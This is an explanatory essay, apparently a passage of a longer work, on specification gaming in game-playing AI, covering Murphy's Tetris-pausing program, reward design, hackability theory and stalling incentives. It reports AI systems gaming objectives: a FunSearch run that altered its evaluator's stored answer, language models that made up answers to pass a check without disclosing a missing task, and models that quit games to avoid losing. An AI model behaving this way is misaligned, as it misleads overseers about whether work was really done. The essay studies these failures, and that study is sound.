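# Game-playing AI that exploits the rules: specification gaming, unpredictable strategies and what they mean for medicine

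## How a program learns to play a game

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Tom Murphy, 2013) described a program that plays Nintendo games. When the program was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game and left it paused. Researchers call this specification gaming, meaning behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving what the designer intended.

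The way the program learned helps explain the pause. Murphy briefly recorded himself playing each game, and the program compared snapshots of the console's memory to find values that tended to rise as he played, such as the score, the level number or a character's position. Its only objective was then to find button presses that made those values rise further. Murphy wanted it to play a decent game of Tetris, but nothing in the code specified what a decent game was or that pausing indefinitely did not count as playing.

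A human player fills such gaps from a lifetime of learning what other people mean. A program of this kind computes with the numbers and instructions that somebody put into it, and an intention that nobody encoded has no effect on the result. Murphy's attempt at *The Karate Kid*, a fighting game, is a clear case. A player wins by driving the opponent's health down, and Murphy's objective could track only values that go up. The point of the fight was therefore missing from the objective, and the automated fighter sometimes faced away from its opponent or threw punches with nobody in reach. (It still got further than Murphy had in his own recording.)

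### Rules, score and intended goal

When people talk about a program playing a game, they tend to confuse the rules the software enforces, the score the program receives and the designer's goal.

Software enforces only what its code checks. The code of *Super Mario Bros.* counts a stomp if Mario is moving downward when he touches an enemy, even if the enemy is above him. A player would say that Mario defeats an enemy by jumping on its head. Murphy's program found the difference by trying button presses. Mario rose towards an enemy's feet, began to fall just before they touched, and got a bounce that carried him to a platform he would otherwise have missed. The program treated what a player would call a bug like any other result of pressing buttons.

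The number a program receives can also differ from the score on the screen. In the 2010s researchers at Google DeepMind trained a program called DQN on 49 Atari video games. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, explains that DQN received +1 whenever the score rose, −1 whenever it fell and 0 otherwise, so a gain of ten points counted the same as a gain of a thousand. The researchers did this because the games keep score on very different scales and they wanted to use the same learning settings for all of them. DQN therefore learned to raise a number derived from the score, and the score is itself a stand-in for skilled play.

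A proxy is a measured quantity that a designer writes down in place of the intended goal. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of a robot that should move a mug within a certain time without breaking anything. The designer might penalize the robot for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place, and encourage it to keep its distance from other objects. Each of these terms is sensible, but none directly measures whether anything breaks.

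Choosing a reward seems easier for a game, since a game has a winner. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program that also earns reward for taking pieces might find a way to take pieces but lose the game. However, wins may be rare. A program that starts out moving more or less at random can go a very long time without earning a reward, so designers are tempted to add smaller rewards for progress, each of which is a new proxy for winning. Sutton and Barto prefer to leave the reward unchanged and give the program a first guess at how good each position is.

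A proxy can also be useful. Sutton and Barto report experiments in which a learner with limited time, computing power or information came closer to the designer's goal when its reward differed from that goal. They compare this with taste. People cannot directly sense the nutritional value of most foods, so they evolved to like certain flavours, which works fairly well until the food supply changes.

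Writing the objective more carefully helps, but only up to a point, because designers cannot write rules against problems they have not thought of. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) observe in *Specification gaming* that the false assumptions behind a badly specified task are often details the designer never considered.

### Search, evolution and reinforcement learning

A program can arrive at a strategy that nobody wrote down by search, by evolution, by reinforcement learning or by some mixture of them.

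Search means trying moves in a simulator and keeping the best. Murphy's program did this with an emulator, software that imitates the console and lets a program save the game at any point, try some button presses, look at the result and go back. The program couldn't try every sequence, because the controller's eight buttons give 256 combinations and the console reads them about sixty times a second, which makes roughly 10¹⁴⁴ ways to spend one second. Instead, it took about forty short sequences of presses at a time, ran each in the emulator, followed each with a range of possible continuations, and kept the sequence that did best on the objective. It then repeated the process from the new position.

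Chess programs search too, exploring a tree of moves and replies and using a formula to score the positions at the ends of the branches. A program can search without learning anything, and it can discard its calculations after each move. Looking further ahead usually yields moves that are better by whatever measure the search uses.

An evolutionary method selects among whole strategies, called policies. A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. The method lets each policy in a batch play for a while, keeps those that scored highest, adds random variations of them and repeats. Sutton and Barto point out that this makes little use of what happens during a game. If a policy wins at noughts and crosses, every move it prescribes gets credit, including moves for positions that never came up. Selection also favours anything that raises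 the final score, however it does so.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy during play to favour actions that led to reward. At each step the learner receives a description of the current situation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a single number, the reward. The environment is everything the program acts on: the game, its physics, its score counter and the software that runs it. Sutton and Barto treat even the calculation of the reward as part of the environment, because the reward defines the task and the learner must not be able to change it at will. In practice, software enforces this separation, and flaws in that software can let the learner influence how its reward is calculated.

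Noughts and crosses is a simple example. The program keeps a table that gives every possible board a number, which is its estimate of the chance of winning from there. Boards with three of its own marks in a row get 1, lost and drawn boards get 0, and all others start at 0.5. The program usually chooses the move that leads to the board with the highest number, but occasionally it moves at random to reach positions it would otherwise never see. After each non-random move, it shifts the earlier board's number a small fraction of the way towards the later board's number. If the fraction is one tenth and a board valued at 0.5 leads straight to a win, its value becomes 0.55.

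Over many games, these corrections spread back from the final position towards the opening. Against a short-sighted opponent, the program learns to set traps several moves deep, although nobody coded them and it compares only the boards it can reach with its next move. Random moves are one way a learner can find a loophole that nobody showed it.

Other methods adjust the policy itself. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes policy optimisation, in which the policy is a function whose parameters the algorithm tunes to maximise the reinforcement learning objective.

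These approaches overlap. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) includes look-ahead planning and "gradient-free" policy optimisation, a broader family that includes evolution, under reinforcement learning, but Sutton and Barto leave evolution out of their book. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a search guided partly by a database of human games and partly by reinforcement learning.

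### Reward over time

An action can cost something now and pay later, so a learner needs a way to add up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual sum is the discounted return. Write Rₜ₊₁ for the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ (gamma) for the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that the designer chooses. The return from step t is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + γ³Rₜ₊₄ + …

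Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. Sutton and Barto set an exercise in which γ is 0.5 and the rewards are −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2, after which the game ends. The return from the start is −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2. If the program could instead take an immediate reward of 1 and end the game, a program that maximises its return would still choose the path that starts with a loss, because 2 is more than 1. If γ were 0, only the next reward would count, and the program would take the 1.

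The discount factor is part of the objective the designer sets. In another of the textbook's exercises, a robot in a maze gets +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and after a while it shows no improvement. The designer wanted a quick escape, but nothing in the objective favours speed, because escaping after ten steps and escaping after a thousand both give a return of 1. With γ at 0.9, an escape on the tenth step is worth about 0.39 and an escape on the hundredth almost nothing. Subtracting one point for every step the robot spends in the maze would also favour a quick escape.

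Discounting also determines the value of continuing forever. A reward of 1 at every step, without end, has a total discounted value of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. In that case, continuing forever is worth more than a one-off reward of 5 for finishing.

### What a neural network stores

A table is enough for noughts and crosses because the game has few possible positions. Backgammon has about 10²⁰, and a program can visit only a tiny fraction of them, so it has to apply what it learned in one position to similar ones. Programs usually do this with a neural network.

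A neural network is a calculation divided among many simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero) and passes the answer on. The network's input is the pixels of the screen or the points of the board, and its output is a set of numbers that the program uses to choose an action. Training changes the weights, which are the network's parameters.

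Training typically starts from random weights. For each weight, an algorithm called backpropagation estimates how a small change would affect the network's performance on the chosen measure, and the program then shifts the weight slightly in the direction that improves performance. Rudner and Toner describe this process as gradually tweaking the numbers that make up the model. DQN trained on 50 million frames of each game, or about 38 days of play.

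The trained network is hard to interpret, partly because it has so many weights. In DQN, one layer of 3,136 units feeds every one of the 512 units in the next, which makes about 1.6 million weights between those two layers alone. The main reason, though, is that no single weight means anything by itself. A person can look up a board in the noughts-and-crosses table and find the estimated chance of winning from it, but DQN's weights contain no entry for "avoid the ghost". A habit that a person watching the game might describe as a rule depends on a great many weights at once, and those weights also help to produce the program's response to quite different screens. People call such a system opaque because, although anyone with the file of weights can repeat the calculation exactly and get the same move, they can't read off why the calculation produced that move.

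Murphy's Tetris program paused the game even though it contained no neural network. Its objective was a weighted collection of lists of memory locations, which he could print and plot, and its search was ordinary code. Opacity makes surprises harder to foresee, but it did not cause this one. The difficulty starts earlier, when a designer decides to specify behaviour through a number. Sutton and Barto note that a designer who conveys a wish only indirectly, through a reward signal, will not know how closely the program fulfils it until the learning is complete.

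## What counts as specification gaming

The definition of specification gaming given earlier follows a 2020 article by Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind. Applying it requires identifying a literal objective that the program did well on, an outcome that somebody wanted, and a gap between the two.

One of their examples is a program that had to learn to stack Lego with a robot arm. The designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the program for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block, which sounds like a fair description of a stacked block. Instead of learning the difficult task of picking the red block up and placing it on the blue one, the program flipped it over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward. After seeing the flipped block, it is obvious that a fuller specification would also have required the red block's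 top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment and any extra rewards as part of the specification, along with the reward formula. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) divide their cases similarly in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour. Sometimes the reward itself is wrong and needs rewriting. In other cases the reward is reasonable, but a bug or omission in the environment lets the program get round the task, so the environment needs fixing. Dharna and Lu's team add that the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment define the task together.

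A flawed specification can also go unnoticed for a long time. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and stay closer to what the designer wanted. Good behaviour from a weak program is therefore poor evidence that its objective is right.

### What the public list can show

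Krakovna started a public list of specification gaming cases in April 2018 by merging several older lists. It held 30 cases at first and around 60 when the DeepMind article appeared. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she cited over 70 and called the evidence for specification gaming strong. Anyone can submit a case through a form, and Krakovna decides whether it fits the definition. She leaves out solutions that are merely surprising or poor.

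The list is good evidence that specification gaming happens with many different methods and takes designers by surprise. With sixty cases, it is harder to argue that the designer should have closed that particular loophole, as people tend to do when they hear of only one.

Nobody can work out a rate of specification gaming from the list, because people don't submit the programs they trained without any such result. The list also omits loopholes that no one noticed, which biases it in the other direction. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes the known cases as largely observational, meaning that somebody trains or deploys a system and then finds the shortcut. The collection by Dharna and colleagues has the same limit. It contains 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new and told first-hand by the scientists involved. Dharna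 and colleagues chose the anecdotes partly for what they teach, mostly left out demonstrations that researchers had staged to see whether a system would misbehave, and included discoveries that everyone welcomed.

To measure how often models game specifications, researchers need a fixed set of tasks and a rule for what counts. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings for language models, each with a way to score well by doing something unintended. In one setting, the model has to complete several tasks, each described in its own file, but one file is empty. The prompt explains that the check only requires an answer to every task in roughly the right format. The model games the specification if it makes up an answer that passes the check and doesn't mention that the task was missing. Every frontier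 model they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. These rates come from tasks designed to contain a loophole, so they don't carry over to tasks in general.

### A formal version

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when maximising a proxy could make things worse. They suppose that there is a true reward function, which captures what the designer wants, and compare it with the proxy. Write J₁(π) for the value of a policy π under the first reward function, meaning the discounted return it earns on average, and J₂(π) for its value under the second. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

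J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises one value and lowers the other. The pair is unhackable if no switch between policies in the set does this. Ties are allowed, so a proxy can still be unhackable if it gives two policies the same value when the designer prefers one of them.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives a point only for the attic. Cleaning just the attic then scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen on the proxy (1 to 0) but lower on the true reward (1 to 2), so this pair of proxy and true reward is hackable. A proxy that leaves out only the kitchen does better, as three of the robot's policies show.

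| Rooms the robot cleans | True reward | Proxy that leaves out the kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attic | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 |

Switching from one row to another never raises one number while lowering the other. The proxy doesn't count the benefit of cleaning the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. The same holds for all eight combinations of rooms.

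This depends on the robot's choice for each room being fixed rather than random. Suppose it can also use a policy of always cleaning the attic and tossing a coin to decide whether to clean the bedroom. This policy earns an average of 1.5 on both measures. Switching to it from cleaning the attic and kitchen raises the proxy from 1 to 1.5 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.5, so adding this one policy makes the pair hackable.

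Skalse and colleagues consider the set of all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose their actions by chance. They prove that, in environments with finitely many situations and actions, a pair of reward functions is hackable over this set unless the two are equivalent (they rank all policies in the same order) or at least one is trivial (it gives every policy the same value).

The reason is geometric. A policy's value is the sum, over every action in every situation, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy leads there, with later visits discounted. Changing the policy shifts these visit counts, and each reward function has a direction of change in which value rises fastest. Two reward functions are like two ways of paying a walker, one by how far north they get and the other by how far north-east. A step to the west-north-west gains money under the first scheme and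 loses it under the second. Whenever the two directions differ, some step raises value under one reward function and lowers it under the other, and a policy whose probabilities can vary freely can take that step.

Skalse and colleagues show that if the designer considers only a finite list of policies, any true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Roughly, they change the true reward gradually towards one that would reverse the order of two policies, and stop when the two tie. Restricting attention to policies that score close to the best, or to policies that are nearly free of randomness, does not work, because both sets still leave room for small steps in every direction.

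*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to the original theorem by adding the condition that the visit counts of the listed policies must not all lie on one line. The simplest exception is a list of two policies, where a second reward function can only rank them the same way, reverse them or tie them. The finite result guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but a designer cannot use it to check whether their own proxy is safe. It also doesn't cover a neural network that outputs a probability for each action, because training can adjust those probabilities by tiny amounts and so isn't limited to a short list of policies.

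The theorem establishes that a bad switch exists somewhere, but training may never come near it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if they disagree only about a policy that scores badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also report that Pan and colleagues built flawed proxies by hand, trained programs on them and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the field still needs a formal definition that captures realistic cases, and it uses "reward hacking" for a learned policy that scores well on the proxy and badly on the true reward. This is closer to specification gaming in DeepMind's sense, which concerns what a program did, whereas hackability is a property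 of two reward functions before any training.

### Failures and surprises that look similar

A program that fails to learn, or that learns and then breaks down, usually does badly by every measure, including the one its designer wrote down. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The agent was not earning the reward either, so it had not found a loophole.

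During training, the same agent had learned to follow an expert bot that visited the spheres in the correct order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited them in a wrong order, the agent followed it just as skilfully and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations although the training objective was correct.

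The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels and then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

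The researchers also considered whether the agents were heading for the tall wall at the end of each level, but further experiments suggested that they had simply learned to go right. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it.

An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so its success rate needs to be compared with a baseline. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and the baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It did not seek out the coin and would run past it.

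A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin isn't gaming its specification, because it earns nothing and so doesn't satisfy the literal objective. The remedy also differs. Rewriting the reward would not have helped, since it was already correct, but more varied training levels did. One could still argue that CoinRun belongs under specification gaming, because Krakovna and colleagues include the training environment in the specification, and somebody chose to put every coin at the right-hand end.

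Tampering with the score is harder to separate from specification gaming. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to write programs and an automatic evaluator to score them. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch once found the correct answer that the evaluator kept in the computer's memory for comparison, and altered it to make it easier to match. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes changing the function that computes the reward from changing the information that goes into it.

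Researchers disagree about how to classify tampering. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking, though they find the line between the two somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the description of the situation recorded its effects. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that one can see tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. Whether it counts as specification gaming depends on what "the literal objective" means. FunSearch satisfied the objective if that is the number the program receives, but not if it is the sentence "match the correct answer". The first reading is more useful here because the number drives the search. Under that reading, tampering is a form of specification gaming.

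A strategy can be surprising without being specification gaming. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat champion players partly with very large bets, called overbets, that were not then part of top-level play. Nobody had told it to bet that way, but this was not specification gaming because the bets helped it win at poker, as its designers wanted. The same is true of AlphaGo's move 37, which startled Go experts and helped to win the game.

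### When nobody stated the intention

Calling any of these cases gaming requires someone to say what the intended outcome was, and often nobody wrote it down beforehand. A critic can therefore object that "gaming" is just a label for results the designer dislikes. Krakovna and colleagues concede part of this. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped Lego block at one end and move 37 at the other, and say there is no objective way to tell them apart. They also note that whether a solution counts as gaming depends on the purpose. A researcher who uses an Atari game to test whether an algorithm can maximise a score should be pleased when it discovers a loophole. The formal definition does not answer the critic's objection, because it takes as given the true reward, which is what the critic is questioning.

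For games, a good reply is that the intention is usually public. CoastRunners is a boat race with points for hitting targets along the way, and a trained agent circled in a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing. Dharna and colleagues observe that a human player understands that the targets are not the main objective. They also describe agents that learned to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units and their shields, and some units' shields grow back. The agents could have finished off those units, but let them recover and then damaged them again. Anyone who knows the game can see, without asking the designers, that this is a bad way to fight a battle. The norm existed before the program, so the designers cannot have invented it to explain away a disappointing result.

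Norms are less useful for deciding what counts as specification gaming when players disagree. People who compete to finish *Super Mario Bros.* as fast as possible value the kind of bug that Murphy's program found, but other players may consider using it cheating. Players can also accept that a strategy is legal and still want it banned, as with the wargame fleets that led organisers to rewrite a tournament's rules. Researchers also disagree about whether a language model told to win at chess should treat the usual limits on how to win as part of the instruction.

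Outside games, there may be no settled practice to consult. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings may be too ambiguous for a model to tell which behaviour was correct. They respond that in most settings at least one model rarely took the exploit, which suggests that a model could work out the intended behaviour. This is reasonable evidence about the settings as a whole, but it cannot settle a particular disputed answer.

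Krakovna and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a hypothetical system gives drivers directions and aims to satisfy their preferences. It could satisfy them by giving good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. The drivers end up satisfied either way, and it is unclear whether their earlier or later preferences should count as the intention.

A real case from nuclear fusion is just as difficult to classify. Researchers trained a controller to keep plasma, a very hot electrically charged gas, stable inside a reactor by adjusting magnetic coils. Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, recalled in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that the controller succeeded by using coils meant for a different purpose. The physicists were amazed that it worked, but they asked the team never to do it again because it put a lot of mechanical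 strain on the machine and they were afraid something would break. If the intended outcome was only a stable plasma, the controller achieved it by a novel method, much as Libratus won at poker. But if that outcome included a reactor in good condition, which no engineer would have thought to write down, the controller was gaming its specification. The team removed those coils from the controller's options and trained it again.

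## Pausing, stalling and other ways of not losing

Murphy's Tetris program paused the game because the pause button was among the presses it could make, and some of the numbers it was designed to raise probably kept rising during the pause.

### What Murphy's program was maximising

The Nintendo console has only 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, and games usually keep each important fact, such as the number of lives, at a fixed location in it. Murphy's software looked for lists of locations whose values rose during his recording, comparing the values the way a dictionary orders words. When the player goes from World 1-4 to World 2-1 in *Super Mario Bros.*, the level number drops from 4 to 1. The pair still counts as rising if the software compares the world number first and looks at the level number only when the worlds are equal.

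A list qualified if its value never went down over some sample of the recording. The software built some lists from the whole recording, some from a tenth of it and some from widely spaced frames. It varied the samples because a value such as Mario's position may dip briefly while he gets round an obstacle. It then weighted each list by how far its value had risen between the first frame and the last.

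The ideal list by this standard starts at its lowest value, ends at its highest and climbs steadily in between, as a clock does. Games have counters that go up with every frame, and others that mark the current position in the music. When Murphy plotted the objective for Tetris, he found what appeared to be frame counters, rising smoothly throughout the recording.

These counters had already caused trouble while Murphy was developing the program. Its candidate plans sometimes all turned into pressing nothing, because waiting improved some part of the objective. He limited how common any one sequence of presses could become and always included some random plans, but he left the counters in.

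The program built its plans out of pieces of Murphy's own play. It cut his recording into chunks of ten frames, about a sixth of a second each, and strung them together, using the common chunks more often. Start pauses a Nintendo game, but players also press it to get through the opening menus. Murphy had pressed it while recording, so it was in the chunks. (In Tetris the program spent several seconds going into the menu and back out to the title screen before it began a game at all.)

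Each plan was between 50 and 800 frames long, so the longest covered about 13 seconds. A disaster further off than that did not affect what the program did next.

### Two pauses

In *Bubble Bobble*, dinosaurs trap monsters in bubbles and then pop them. On its last life and in a bad position, the program paused the game for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds. During the pause it kept replacing its plans until one turned out well. It then unpaused, followed that plan and quickly killed three monsters. Murphy explains that pausing probably registered as modest progress because values such as the music position were still advancing. The program's behavior resembles that of a person who pauses a difficult game to think, which nobody would object to.

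The program did much worse at Tetris. Placing a piece earns a few points, which may be why it stacked pieces as fast as it could instead of packing them together. Murphy rated the placement as worse than random. The program played a little more sensibly as the screen filled up, probably because some of its plans now reached far enough ahead to include the end of the game. It never cleared a line. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it paused and never unpaused. In *Bubble Bobble*, the search could find a way out by chance, but in Tetris every plan that resumed play presumably led to the end of the game.

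Murphy does not report which values kept rising in the paused Tetris game. *Pause Manipulation Showcase* (2021), by a player called trapmix21, shows that a player can choose the next piece in the same version of Tetris by timing a pause correctly. This is some indirect evidence that something in memory keeps changing while the game is paused.

Murphy tuned his search on *Super Mario Bros.* and ran it on Tetris with the same settings. The program did not learn to avoid losing over thousands of lost games, as a trained network might. Nobody gave it a high score to aim for, and the score was only one of many values that fed into its objective. People usually tell the story differently. The games site Kotaku, for example, later wrote that Murphy had used high scores to teach the program, and that it paused to prevent itself from ever losing.

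The objective also had no term for losing, and the same program wasted lives in other games. After finishing World 1-2 of *Super Mario Bros.*, it jumped into the first pit of 1-3. Murphy thought it did this because lives did not count in the objective and the restart set Mario back by only one screen. In *Bubble Bobble* it wasted its early lives, apparently because dying was a quick way to get to the corner of the screen. The end of a Tetris game presumably scored badly because values that had been rising fell or stopped rising.

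### How a penalty for losing can reward stalling

A program that is penalized for losing can also stall. Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 1 for losing and a further penalty of c for every step of play, to discourage dawdling. Suppose also that the player is certain to lose eventually but can delay the loss until step T. Tetris fits this description if the player is allowed to pause. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that every game ends with probability 1, because some sequences of pieces finish the game however well the player places them.

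With a discount factor of γ, the steps before the loss cost c + γc + γ²c and so on, which adds up to c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). The loss itself costs γᵀ. The return is therefore

G = −c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) − γᵀ = −c/(1 − γ) + γᵀ(c/(1 − γ) − 1).

Only γᵀ depends on when the player loses, and it shrinks towards zero as T grows. If c is less than 1 − γ, the bracket is negative, so the player does best by pausing forever, which makes γᵀ zero. If c is greater than 1 − γ, the bracket is positive, so the player does best by losing as soon as it can. The returns for γ = 0.99 are as follows.

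| Cost per step | Lose at step 10 | Lose at step 100 | Pause forever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.90 | −0.37 | 0 |
| 0.005 | −0.95 | −0.68 | −0.50 |
| 0.01 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.02 | −1.10 | −1.63 | −2.00 |

With a penalty of 0.005 per step, the best policy is still to pause forever. At 0.02, the best policy is to pile the pieces up in the middle and lose as quickly as possible. The preference switches when the penalty c equals 1 − γ, here 0.01, because an endless pause is then penalized exactly as much as an immediate loss. No step penalty gives the player a reason to clear lines for their own sake, because the total reward depends only on when the player loses.

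The objective lacks a reward for playing Tetris. Researchers usually give one point for each cleared line. With the discount factor still at 0.99, the penalty for losing still at 1, and no step cost, a player that clears lines at steps 25, 50 and 75 and loses at step 100 earns 0.78 + 0.61 + 0.47 − 0.37 = 1.49, whereas pausing at the start earns 0. A player that keeps clearing a line every 25 steps for a thousand steps earns about 3.50, so the reward now ranks good play above poor play and both above not playing.

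Pausing is still the better move when the stack is so high that no further line is possible, because playing on brings the penalty and pausing brings neither penalty nor reward. In *Wireheading :)*, a discussion of Murphy's program on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that the program would still have paused even if it had searched deeply enough to make lines. That seems right about the last moment before a loss, although a program that made lines would reach that moment much later.

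A designer who wants the program to finish its games could remove the penalty for losing, since a loss already ends the program's chance to clear more lines, and bring back a small penalty for each step. In a hopeless position, the program then loses less reward by letting the last piece fall than by pausing. In any other position, clearing lines earns more than the steps take away, provided that the step penalty is small enough. *lmgame-Bench* (2025), which tests language models on games, combines a step penalty with other terms in its simplified Tetris puzzle. The example turn brings a reward of −0.1, but the model can earn points by filling the bottom row and has a limited number of moves.

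A better reward does not guarantee that a program will learn the game. *I Built the First Purely Learned Frame-by-Frame Tetris AI*, by the pseudonymous hobbyist Stat Phantom, describes training networks on the Nintendo version mainly by rewarding cleared lines. Four single-network versions improved for a while and then collapsed, which Stat Phantom attributes to the long gap between pressing a button and completing a line. A version that used one network to choose where pieces should go and another to move them averaged 58 lines a game at its peak. Stat Phantom ran each version only once, so the results are weak evidence about the designs, but they do show that a program rewarded mainly for clearing lines can learn to clear them.

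### Taking the pause away

The simplest fix is to remove the pause button. *GameWorld* (2026), a set of tests for AI models that play games, leaves pausing off its list of legal actions for Tetris. In one version of the controls, a model can choose to wait briefly, but the pieces keep falling. Without a pause, a player can delay losing for long only by clearing lines, so even a score that only penalised losing would favour good play.

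Murphy disliked simply blacklisting the Start button. That would have stopped the program from pausing *Tetris*, but it would also have prevented its escape in *Bubble Bobble*. He suggested letting the search skip a turn instead, so that it could look for better plans without pausing the game.

Another option is to stop runs that are no longer making progress. *VideoGameBench* (2025), which tests whether models can complete popular video games, ended a run if the screen stayed exactly the same for more than 100 steps. It did this to save research money, which is sensible, but the same rule could backfire in training. With a penalty of 0.005 per step, an endless pause carries a total penalty of 0.50, while a pause cut off after 100 steps carries only 0.32. The cut-off therefore makes stalling more attractive, unless the designer counts it as a loss.

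A time penalty must also keep increasing while the program does nothing. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, includes one about GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. The researchers limited how much processor time a repaired program could use, to prevent runaway computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, and a sleeping program uses no processor time.

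### When the opponent can lose first

Stalling works much better when an opponent can make the first mistake. *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (2025) describes an agent that played simulated tennis with a heavy penalty for losing a point and only a moderate reward for winning one. It mostly blocked the ball back or hit defensive lobs, and it won 98% of its matches. The paper calls this "survival tennis" and attributes it to both the reward and the simulation, in which long rallies didn't tire the players and opponents never adapted to a predictable player. Since the agent won, this counts as specification gaming only if its designers wanted tennis that a human player would recognise.

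*Winning at All Cost* (2025) reports that when researchers told language models not to lose at noughts and crosses, the models frequently avoided defeat by quitting the game. There was also a threat to stall in the final of the wargame tournament whose organisers later rewrote the rules.

### Dying for points in Road Runner

In the Atari game *Road Runner*, the player runs from a coyote and earns points for eating birdseed and for knocking the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit in which the agent learns to lose a life at a precise moment so that it repeats part of Level 1. It can collect more points there than on Level 2, because Level 2 takes a long time to master.

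The exploit was already known. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) had listed *Road Runner* among eight Atari games where simple trial and error finds a "score exploit", which the paper defines as maximising the score without achieving the game's stated objective.

Saunders and colleagues describe it a little differently, as a local optimum, where small changes to the policy lower the score although some quite different policy would raise it. An agent that had mastered Level 2 would presumably score more by staying alive. If so, the highest-scoring policy is also the one the designer wanted, and the score is misleading only for the mediocre policies that the agent managed to find. I would still count this as specification gaming, because the agent raised its score by dying, but better exploration might fix it without any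 change to the reward. Krakovna and colleagues warned that a stronger algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one misses, but in this case a stronger algorithm might stop using the loophole.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising deaths on Level 1. They made the penalty larger than the total discounted reward an agent could earn in a game, so that dying could never be worthwhile. The agent died far less often than one without the penalty, but it never stopped dying completely.

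The researchers investigated the same problem in *Pong*, where they penalised the agent for moving its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of making the forbidden move kept drifting between about one in a billion and 0.3. Further training apparently overwrote what the agent had learned, so it had to repeat the mistake to relearn how bad it was. When the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take its most probable action, it stopped attempting the move. In *Road Runner*, they also trained a separate network to block fatal moves, which greatly reduced the deaths. An early version failed when the agent found a way of dying that the network did not recognise.

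Calculations like the one for Tetris therefore show a designer which policy a reward favours, but not whether training will find that policy and keep it.

### Crashing the opponent

In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class on AI at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament of noughts and crosses, played on an infinitely large board with five in a row needed to win. Most students entered programs that searched through possible moves, but according to Lehman and colleagues, one entry was a neural network that its designer had evolved.

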